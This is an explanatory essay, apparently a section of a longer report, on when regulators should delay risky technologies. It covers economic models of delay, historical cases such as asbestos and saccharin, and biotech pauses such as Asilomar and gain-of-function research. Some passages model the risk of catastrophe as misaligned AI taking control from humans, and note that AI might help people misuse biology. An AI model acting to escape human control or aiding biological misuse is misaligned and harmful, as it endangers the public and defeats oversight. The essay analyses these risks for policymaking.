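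*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares restrictions imposed in advance with making firms pay for harm afterwards. Liability often does better, because it lets firms proceed while giving them a reason to take possible harm into account. This advantage shrinks as the possible harm grows, because liability gives a firm little reason to avoid a catastrophe it could never pay for.

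### Speed limits

Developers usually learn about a technology before regulators do, and may have reasons to keep quiet. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for rules that work well regardless of how much or how fast a developer learns. Their answer resembles a regulatory sandbox. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part and can then develop the technology up to a hard limit without further charges.

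The reasoning assumes that the developer is keener to continue than the regulator. If bad news leads even the developer to want to stop early, the regulator would want to stop too, so nothing should discourage the developer from stopping. The hard limit is for cases where the developer is still just optimistic enough to continue but the regulator would stop. The limit can change as the regulator gathers its own evidence.

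Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extended this to technologies that people learn about both by using them and by letting time pass. The regulator caps how far a firm can expand in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Each cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly.

The invented technology is an example of how this could work when harm can be discovered only through use. The regulator would cap first-year use at 58% of full scale and raise the cap to 100% if no harm appeared. Without the cap, a firm that bore only a tenth of the damage would deploy everywhere at once. If the firm's private tests had already shown that the technology was harmful, it would expect to lose 30 for a gain of 10 and would not start, so the regulator would benefit from the tests even without knowing about them.

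Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this kind of cap gives the best guaranteed result however the firm learns, and for a wide range of motives that make it too eager. When there are a finite number of possible scales of use, the cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. This matters because firms may ignore a limit they expect the regulator to abandon.

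The proof does not show where to set the cap. The regulator still needs a probability of harm, and it must be able to measure the scale of use and stop anything above the limit. A cap also cannot speed up firms that are less eager than society would like. For example, a company may hesitate over a vaccine that mainly benefits people who will never pay for it.

### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

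Waiting can give people time to make a technology safer as well as to find out whether it is safe. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines two promises a regulator of frontier AI might make. One is to keep the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, below a monthly ceiling. The other is to delay each stage of development by at most 12 months, so that a rival does not take the lead.

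In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and researching how to make it safe. If the company doesn't delay, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe over that period is 75%, and three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months.

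Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the danger has to halve nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

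Under Li Gan's proposed policy, the company first spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its capacity instead of half. The rest continues to go to safety research.

This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at that minimum and 2% at the assumed productivity. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, but they lose 13% of the five-year value of the company's services because most of that value comes later.

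A company that stopped serving customers for two and a half years would also lose the income that pays for its computers, but in the model computing power keeps growing whatever the company does. A milder policy looks more practical. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of safety work at the start would be enough. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

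The model also shows when a further month of waiting helps. Its net benefit is

m × A − w,

where *m* is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the total danger still ahead and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model running for that month. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117, so waiting reduces the danger. By month 16 it is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for the research to protect.

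The 75% risk, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*. None of these figures was measured. Li Gan worked out the productivity of safety research from the project's judgement that regulation could cut the risk to about 40%. Other estimates of the risk are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%.

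A lower starting risk would not change the 57% and 69% requirements if the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion. The requirements depend more on whether early safety research still works on later models. If half of that research stopped being useful as models improved, even the assumed productivity would be too low to meet both promises.

### How much risk to accept for growth

The models so far compare using a technology now with using it later. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones instead asked whether people should accept any risk of extinction in return for faster growth. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, the answer in his model depends crucially on how averse people are to risk and whether there is a limit to how much they can benefit from extra income.

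For example, suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6, on a scale where a 1% rise in income adds about 0.01. Suppose also that AI will either multiply everyone's income by ten or cause extinction, which is worth 0.

If each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, life at ten times today's income is worth about 8.3. People should then accept up to a 28% chance of extinction to reach that income, and up to a 43% chance for a hundredfold rise.

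If extra income loses its value faster, so that welfare can never exceed 7, life at ten times today's income is worth 6.9. The acceptable risk is then 13%, and no rise in income could justify a risk above about 14%. Two officials who agree on every forecast about AI could therefore still disagree about whether to proceed, because they differ on how quickly extra income loses its value.

Jones's model does not include learning. Someone who would accept a 13% risk if the choice were now or never should still wait when a year of research would halve that risk and they would lose little from the delay.

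### The assumptions that decide the result

Whether a decision is reversible depends partly on what officials do beforehand. Suppose a year of use reveals whether the invented technology is harmful, but there is a chance η that nobody can then withdraw it. Deploying now is worth 90 − 60η, while waiting is worth 80 if it would also reveal whether the technology is harmful. If η is 50%, deployment is worth 60 and the official should wait. If keeping old systems running in hospitals or factories cuts η to 10%, deployment is worth 84 and the official should go ahead. Preserving the ability to withdraw a technology can therefore remove the need for delay. This is possible for a care robot that the manufacturer can recall, but not for an organism that spreads by itself or an AI model whose weights are public.

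Anyone who argues for waiting should also specify what evidence they expect and who will produce it. With AI, waiting alone may reveal little while companies keep their evidence private. A delay is more useful if developers must share their results or run a limited trial during it. If a harm can only be discovered through use, a trial is better than a ban, as long as the trial itself could not cause a catastrophe.

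Waiting is less valuable when a rival might deploy first. Suppose there is a chance *r* that another country deploys the irreversible technology while the official waits, and that the harm would reach everyone. Waiting is then worth 80 − 60r, so it is still better than deploying now unless *r* is above 83%. If coming second also halved the benefits, waiting would be better only if *r* were below 50%. Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo all leave rivals out of their models, and Li Gan includes them only as a fixed limit on delay. Their results therefore apply best where a country is well ahead or others would also hold back.

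When rivals are close, measures that need no delay become more attractive. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and build up their ability to regulate it well later. Companies can also move computing power from customers to safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan calculates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without postponing any stage of development, but customers would lose 11.5% of the value of services during the 18 months.

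Both of Li Gan's policies depend on safety research working. If it achieved nothing, a rule limiting the computing power spent on development would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower development would keep dangerous models in use for longer. A pause at the very start would still lower the chance by 4.7 points, but only because the company would later have more computing power and pass through the dangerous stages faster. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. A regulator considering a long delay would benefit greatly from knowing this, because the delay could prevent most of the danger or add to it.

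## Have regulators more often acted too early or too late?

In the models of waiting, officials act as soon as the evidence arrives. In the best-known collections of past cases, officials usually acted years or decades later, and they rarely imposed restrictions that turned out to be needless. Both findings depend heavily on how researchers chose and labelled the cases, so officials can't derive an error rate from them and apply it to a new technology.

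### The "Late lessons" volumes

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 case histories, including asbestos, X-rays, mad cow disease and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The agency, an EU body that supplies environmental information to policymakers, chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood. It asked specialists when the first credible warning came, what regators did about it, what losses resulted from their action or inaction, and what others could learn.

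*Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of a European Environment Agency volume, reports that effective action usually came years or decades after someone identified the problem, and in some cases more than a century after. Adequate information often existed, but regulators discounted it or never received it. Sometimes nobody had done the research. British officials cited the lack of evidence that infected cows passed mad cow disease to their calves, but research on the question began only in 1989, three years after the disease was first identified, and eventually showed that cows did pass it on.

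The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added about 20 cases. Some were old disasters, such as leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, but scientists still disagreed about others, such as mobile phones and genetically modified crops. For nine older health hazards, the agency concluded that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier. In 1925, for example, many American experts warned against leaded petrol and an equally effective alcohol additive was available, but the phase-out didn't begin until the 1970s.

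### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* follows the mineral's history, mainly in Britain, and shows how long each step can take.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reports that the dust injures workers' lungs |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work |
| 1930 | A British government study finds asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers with at least 20 years' service |
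| 1931 | Britain requires dust control in parts of the manufacturing process |
| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the expected risk of lung cancer in workers exposed for at least 20 years |
| 1960 | Doctors in South Africa report 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer, and trace all but two to asbestos |
| 1964 | Most experts accept that asbestos causes mesothelioma |
| 1998 | Britain adopts a ban on all asbestos, which takes effect the next year |

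The asbestos ban came 100 years after the first warning, but that figure overstates the error. Deane's 1898 report justified a survey of workers' deaths, which she proposed and nobody carried out. It did not justify a ban, because asbestos was protecting people from fire and nobody knew then that it caused cancer. The 34-year delay between 1964 and the ban is harder to defend, because substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s.

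A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030, and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The estimate does not appear to subtract the extra cost of using substitutes earlier.

Regulators acted late on asbestos partly because the diseases it causes appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. By the time doctors could measure the harm from a given level of dust, factories had usually lowered that level, and managers could say the new one was safe. Nobody could disprove this for another few decades. Managers and workers also pointed to the healthy pensioners at company parties, but this evidence left out the people who had died. Toxicologists later worried that some carbon nanotubes, which are long and thin like asbestos fibres, could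 act in the same way.

### The search for false alarms

All the cases in the 2001 volume were hazards that regulators had underestimated, as its editors knew. The European Environment Agency's *Signaux précoces et leçons tardives* (2002), a French summary, reports that the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but judged none of them suitable. One candidate for later study was the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Very little failed, which could mean that the repairs worked or that the threat had been small.

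For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that critics had called over-regulation. They collected 88, and accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two criteria:

- a regulator suspected a risk and took mandatory action, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label;
- later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

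A count of their list gives this result:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return severely. In 1976 the government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 the sweetener saccharin had to carry a warning label because it caused bladder cancer in rats, though most scientists now think the mechanism doesn't apply to people. In the fourth case, regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation. Only this case involved restricting a fairly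 new technology, so the review contains little evidence about such restrictions.

A decision to act on a false alarm may still have been reasonable. The swine flu programme cost about $225 million, including lawsuits over a rare nerve disorder linked to the vaccine. The 1968 flu pandemic cost the United States $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 people there. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar economic loss, the programme would have been worth its cost if the chance of a pandemic was at least 12%, even without counting the lives saved. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time.

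### Objections to the record

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, but the two collections cannot support that comparison. The agency picked its 14 original cases because harm had occurred, so it was bound to find warnings that someone should have heeded. Such a book would look the same whether regulators had ignored only those 14 sound warnings or 14,000 unfounded ones as well. The 88 alleged false alarms aren't a random sample either, since most came from a few books by critics of regulation. To compare the two kinds of error, researchers would need to list all the warnings from some past period, including those that officials rightly ignored, and follow each one to its outcome.

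Another problem is that needless restriction leaves few identifiable victims. A worker with mesothelioma has a diagnosis and perhaps a lawsuit, but someone who dies because a company never developed a medicine does not know that the medicine was possible. In the preface to the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency makes nearly the opposite point, that the costs of prevention are tangible and immediate while the costs of inaction are vague and distant. Both can be true, because the evidence available changes over time. Before a decision, firms can say what a restriction will cost them. Decades later, historians can count the people a permitted product killed, but they have no way to count the people a banned product would have saved.

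The reviewers also set a demanding standard for calling an alarm false. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If scientists are so rarely confident that something is harmless, reviewers will rarely be able to confirm a false alarm. If regulators had acted in all 32 unsettled cases, and half eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20.

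In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the criteria could label even a non-existent risk as real. The reviewers sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement. For dioxin, for example, they counted assumed exposures of children to contaminated soil as evidence of danger. Hansen and Tickner admit that their judgements were partly subjective and published the full list so that others could repeat the exercise.

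A more basic difficulty is that a restriction can be excessive even when the risk is real. Critics complained that limits on the insecticide DDT had caused deaths by allowing malaria to spread. The review classifies DDT as a "real risk", which shows that it can do harm but not whether restricting it did more harm than good, the only question that matters under the expected-impact principle. The classification also doesn't show whether the 11 alarms on which regulators never acted did more harm than good. One was the false claim that a childhood vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine even though regulators had not restricted it.

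These objections make the figure of four unreliable, but they don't justify the delay over asbestos or leaded petrol, where officials had good evidence and usable alternatives. The histories are better evidence of how delay happens than of how often it happens.

### The case of irradiated food

Food irradiation is the only one of the four false alarms for which the lost benefits have been estimated. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no further uses until the early 1980s. By then the World Health Organization had concluded that food treated with moderate doses was safe.

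Hansen and Tickner cite an estimate that germs in food cost the United States up to $5.3 billion a year. The Department of Agriculture calculated that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs, and that irradiating 10% of poultry would save up to $50 million a year. At that rate, a 15-year delay would have forfeited up to $750 million in savings on poultry alone and allowed an unknown number of illnesses and deaths.

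Critics doubt that approving food irradiation earlier would have brought these gains. Shoppers were reluctant to buy irradiated food even after regulators allowed it, and many observers consider this the main reason it remains uncommon. Producers could also have prevented many of the same illnesses with cleaner farms and factories, and irradiation might have let them hide poor hygiene. Some scientists thought the safety tests were inadequate, partly because animals refused to eat food treated with very high doses. The delay probably did some harm, but much less than the full estimate.

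### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Since officials will make both kinds of mistake, Collingridge advised them to prefer decisions that they can correct cheaply. This means asking how soon anyone would notice a mistake, how long it would take to put right, and how much damage it would do in the meantime. The expected cost of being wrong is roughly

q × [c × (D + R) + K],

where *q* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *c* is the yearly cost of the mistake, *D* is the number of years before anyone detects it, *R* is the number of years needed to reverse it, and *K* is the one-off cost of doing so.

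Suppose a ban has a 30% chance of being a mistake that costs $20 million a year, takes 3 years to detect and takes another 20 to repeal. Ignoring *K*, the ban's expected cost is 0.3 × 20 × 23 = $138 million. Suppose a temporary limit on sales has a 50% chance of being a mistake, but one that costs $10 million a year, takes 3 years to detect and takes only one more to lift. Its expected cost is 0.5 × 10 × 4 = $20 million. If both would prevent similar harm, the temporary limit is better even though it is more likely to be a mistake.

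The same formula shows why asbestos was so dangerous. Its harm took decades to detect, and much of the damage continued after the bans because people had already inhaled the fibres.

In the swine flu case, one adviser suggested an option that would have been easier to correct: making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others feared that distribution would then take too long. Keeping a choice open in this way is useful only if officials can act on new evidence in time.

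### Planned adaptation and sunset clauses

Under "planned adaptation", a government decides in advance to revise a rule as knowledge improves and arranges to produce that knowledge. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for this in US environmental, health and safety regulation in 2010 and found only a handful of programmes that did both. Limits on fine particles in the air are a good example. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. After the agency set the first limits in 1997, the government paid for a large research programme, and independent scientists rechecked the main studies and broadly confirmed them. Even so, the agency missed the five-year schedule and did not tighten the daily limit until 2006.

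A review clause requires officials to re-examine a rule, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. A sunset clause is stronger, because the rule ends on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. By the early 1980s, some three dozen US states had general sunset laws for their agencies. About a dozen of those states later repealed or suspended the laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few important agencies being closed.

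Lawmakers often renew temporary measures, including those that prevent regulation. In 2004 the US Congress barred most rules to protect passengers on private spacecraft until 2012, so that the industry could gain experience first. It has since extended the bar several times, most recently in 2024, when it moved the expiry date to the start of 2028. An expiry date makes lawmakers decide whether to renew a measure, but it does not ensure that anyone has gathered the evidence they need.

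### Why rules become entrenched

Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly. The US government suspended swine flu vaccination within months, and American officials relaxed their rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, within a few years. But Congress didn't remove the saccharin warning label until 2000, after 23 years.

Rules last partly because firms have already paid to comply with them. If each established firm has spent $10 million on a testing laboratory, repeal will not return the money but will let new competitors avoid the expense, so the established firms may defend a rule they once opposed. Large firms can also pay for lawyers and tests more easily than small ones, so a costly rule can reduce competition and leave fewer companies with a reason to challenge it.

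A rule becomes harder to repeal once other agencies copy it, courts interpret it, and companies build long-term plans around it. An official who repeals it may take the blame for any later accident, but will get little credit for the products that repeal makes possible. In the United States, an agency must also go through much the same procedure to repeal a rule as to adopt one. Hansen and Tickner note that this procedure has become slower and more rigid since the 1970s, which delays the correction of both kinds of mistake.

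Weak rules can become entrenched too. Britain's 1931 asbestos regulations covered only some factory processes and left out the builders and insulation workers who faced greater danger. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the regulations before the government replaced them in 1969. An early rule may mislead the public into thinking the problem has been dealt with.

### When there would be no second chance

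After every case in these collections, people could still study the mistake and do better. No historical record can include a technology that ended civilisation, so the absence of such a disaster is weak evidence that the next technology will be safe. The small number of confirmed false alarms also doesn't make a new warning of catastrophe more likely to be true, because the lists' compilers mostly studied chemicals, foods and medicines.

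The histories are more useful for recognising harm that would be hard to reverse. The European Environment Agency points out that scientists could have noticed warning signs in CFCs and similar chemicals before they knew of any specific damage. These chemicals were new to nature, lasted a long time and would spread across the planet. An official can look for such properties in a self-copying organism or a freely downloadable AI model without first estimating the probability of disaster.

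Regulators also acted early on the global danger from CFCs. Scientists proposed in 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone, and the United States banned them in most spray cans within about four years, well before anyone discovered the ozone hole. But CFCs in spray cans were easy to replace, and the damage built up slowly enough for governments to tighten the rules later. Governments would not have that chance with a technology whose first serious failure was irreversible.

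The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to the 2001 volume recommend setting the required level of proof according to the possible harm, the claimed benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. For a technology that could cause an irrecoverable disaster, this supports acting on weaker evidence than officials would need for a sweetener. The *Conclusions* also accept that too much precaution can do harm. Officials can lift a needless restriction, but this may take decades, as it did with the saccharin label, and they cannot recover the benefits lost in the meantime. The case for early restriction is therefore stronger when the law already names the evidence that would end the restriction.

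## Did restraint before any harm work in biotechnology?

Several times, biologists and governments have held back research before it hurt anyone. In 1974 molecular biologists postponed some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA. Since 2012, flu researchers and the US government have paused work that makes pathogens more dangerous. Since December 2024, a group of scientists has urged colleagues not to build "mirror life", which does not exist yet. The recombinant DNA pause worked best, largely because researchers could test their fears and relax the rules when those fears proved unfounded.

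### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University and his colleagues expected great benefits, but worried that harmless bacteria might pick up genes for cancer or for resistance to antibiotics. Scientists could do this work on an ordinary lab bench in the middle of a city. In July 1974 Berg's group published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until someone had assessed the risks. Most researchers complied, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*.

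In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) records their agreement that most experiments could resume with safeguards matched to the estimated risk, but that a few had to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations for the scientists it funded.

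The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Biological containment had three levels, and the host bacteria at each higher level were less able to live outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed more protection, but researchers could sometimes choose between a stricter laboratory and a bacterium less able to survive outside it.

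Two independent barriers are much safer than one. If one bacterium in a million escaped from the laboratory and one in 100 million of those survived outside, only one in 100 trillion would escape and survive. The real chance would be higher if a single mistake could defeat both barriers, for example if a careless technician also used the wrong strain.

NIH relaxed the rules as evidence came in. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. Tests on mice also suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. NIH loosened the guidelines at the start of 1979, and by 1982 it had exempted most experiments. It considered making the remaining rules voluntary but kept a simpler compulsory version.

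The general pause lasted about seven months, and some kinds of work waited several years. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiments to a high-security laboratory in England. The company Genentech succeeded first, using a gene built from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover. American regulators approved its insulin in 1982, so the rules did not keep the medicine from patients for long.

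Nobody knows of an outbreak caused by recombinant DNA research, but this does not show that the pause prevented one. Later evidence suggests that most of the postponed experiments were safe. The pause still looks reasonable given what scientists knew in 1974, because a short delay did little harm and an escaped organism might have been impossible to recall.

### A model of self-restraint, or a narrow agenda?

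Admirers of Asilomar see scientists who noticed a danger in their own work, stopped, and wrote rules that outsiders could trust. Critics point out that the organisers set the agenda, which concentrated on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. The organisers also paid little attention to commerce, although Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause.

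Issues in Science and Technology describes self-policing as a small part of a longer public process. On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology should be allowed to do the research they covered. A local review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn and questioned scientists about their plans. In February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance that went beyond the federal rules and required a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the stricter rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

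The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists reach agreement in a few days. They knew how to compare laboratories and bacterial strains, but had no special authority on patents or on what parents may do to their children's genes. The omission of weapons is more troubling, because in the 1970s the Soviet Union was building a secret programme that used genetic engineering for biological weapons, even though it had signed the 1972 treaty banning them. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can restrain careless or over-eager colleagues, but no evidence that they can restrain a state, since a conference of biologists could hardly have stopped a government prepared to break a treaty.

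The NIH guidelines have lasted almost 50 years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with rules that would cover all biohazards and require less paperwork for low-risk work. Because the draft rules would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, they would cover privately funded research there too.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

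In late 2011, scientists announced that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Some researchers hoped that such work would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Others feared an accident, or that someone would copy the virus. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that flu researchers voluntarily halted their work until January 2013. They had begun the pause a year earlier, planning to stop for 60 days. Journals published the disputed results before the pause ended.

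Officials used the time to write rules. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) describes new funding requirements for work on H5N1 and 14 other biological agents. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for some research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework for reviewing such proposals. Klotz and Koblentz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's Scientists Working Group, thought the framework's principles were reasonable but its review process was too weak.

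A broader policy followed in May 2024, though officials had dropped some of their original proposals. It was partly a response to concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not receive details of risky projects.

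Institutions had spent a year preparing for the new policy, which was due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that gives a pathogen harmful new abilities. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a replacement. The replacement appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

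| Halt | Length | What came out of it | What it held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause on H5N1 work, from January 2012 | About a year | US funding rules for H5N1 | Transmission studies in flu laboratories |
| US funding pause, from October 2014 | Just over three years | A large study of risks and benefits, and a review framework | 21 projects at first, of which NIH later exempted 10 |
| US suspension, from May 2025 | Still in force when the new policy appeared | A ban on funding one class of work, and a new review body | 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis |

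Officials learned from the pauses that they had drawn the boundaries badly. NIH later exempted almost half of the projects it stopped in 2014, including work on MERS. The tuberculosis projects are an even stranger target for a rule about pandemics, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the new US policy, reports that these projects remain on hold and that the suspension also stopped some antibody research.

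The pauses did much less to settle how dangerous the research is. Recombinant DNA researchers could test a weakened strain and see that it died. The main fear about enhanced pathogens is a rare accident, which a few years of experience will seldom reveal. Suppose 20 projects run each year and each has a 0.1% chance of starting an outbreak. After three years the chance of at least one outbreak would be about 6%, so a clean record would be the most likely result even if the danger were real. A halt produces even less evidence about accidents, because nobody is doing the work that could cause them.

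Supporters of the research could not easily prove its benefits either, because better preparation for an outbreak is hard to credit to one experiment, especially if the outbreak never comes. Officials therefore returned to much the same argument in 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2025.

### The 2026 policy

*Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) divides sensitive work into two main classes. Agencies may not fund "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and may fund "potential" gain-of-function research only after an independent body advises that it is not "dangerous". The body should normally report within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and up to five years of federal life-science funding.

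The two classes are hard to tell apart. A project is dangerous only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote tells reviewers to weigh those consequences against any benefit to developing medicines. The policy says that nobody should do dangerous research under any circumstances, but reviewers must first balance risks and benefits to decide whether the research is dangerous. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thought the policy's purpose was to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

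The American Society for Microbiology also objected, calling the line between the two classes ambiguous and warning that broad definitions and heavy penalties would weaken preparations for outbreaks (ASM, 2026). A cautious university may well abandon a useful project rather than risk five years without federal money. The microbiologists have an interest in keeping their funding, but the large number of tuberculosis projects on hold makes their complaint credible.

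The policy may also be too permissive because it leaves out dangerous outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. It treats work as having the "potential" for a dangerous outcome only if experts would expect that outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". This is the wrong test for the worst accidents, because a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people means 1,000 expected deaths, more than almost any research accident that experts would call likely.

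The funding ban does not apply to research that companies or foundations pay for. The government says it needs new legislation to stop all such work. For now, universities that take federal money must report such privately funded projects every year. Purely computational research is allowed unless it involves a foreign country or body on a list of concern, even though AI models may come to help people misuse biology.

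Agencies were supposed to publish their detailed instructions by mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but the policy does not specify what evidence would lead them to lift the ban on any class of experiment.

In October 2026, NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned its members from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers told reporters that the ban defeats the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Collecting viruses carries some risk of infection, but if scientists don't do it, they may learn of a new disease only after people fall ill.

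### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from the right-handed form and its proteins from the left-handed one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to stop such a bacterium.

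Mirror life once attracted public funders. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article by the journalist Stephen Ornes, describes a February 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria became one of their favourites. Ornes writes that Open Philanthropy began paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt that same year to study biosecurity, including the risks of mirror life.

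In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science*, and in a long accompanying technical report, that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and crops and spread through the environment. Some of them had worked towards mirror life and given it up, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The group called for a moratorium and a public debate (Congressional Research Service, *Mirror Life*). John Glass, one of the scientists, said that none of them had thought of a countermeasure good enough to protect the biosphere (quoted in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

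Scientists discussed the warning in 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies, which published *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) from their workshop. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board said that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts of a mirror organism and that further progress could bring down the cost. Its brief, available from United Nations University, recommends international guardrails well before anyone could make such an organism. Four months later the US policy on dangerous research barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms.

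Most experts think mirror life is 10 to 30 years away. The geneticist George Church disagrees, saying in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. However, BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports that nobody has yet built even an ordinary living cell from scratch, and that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror one.

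### Is the warning premature or too broad?

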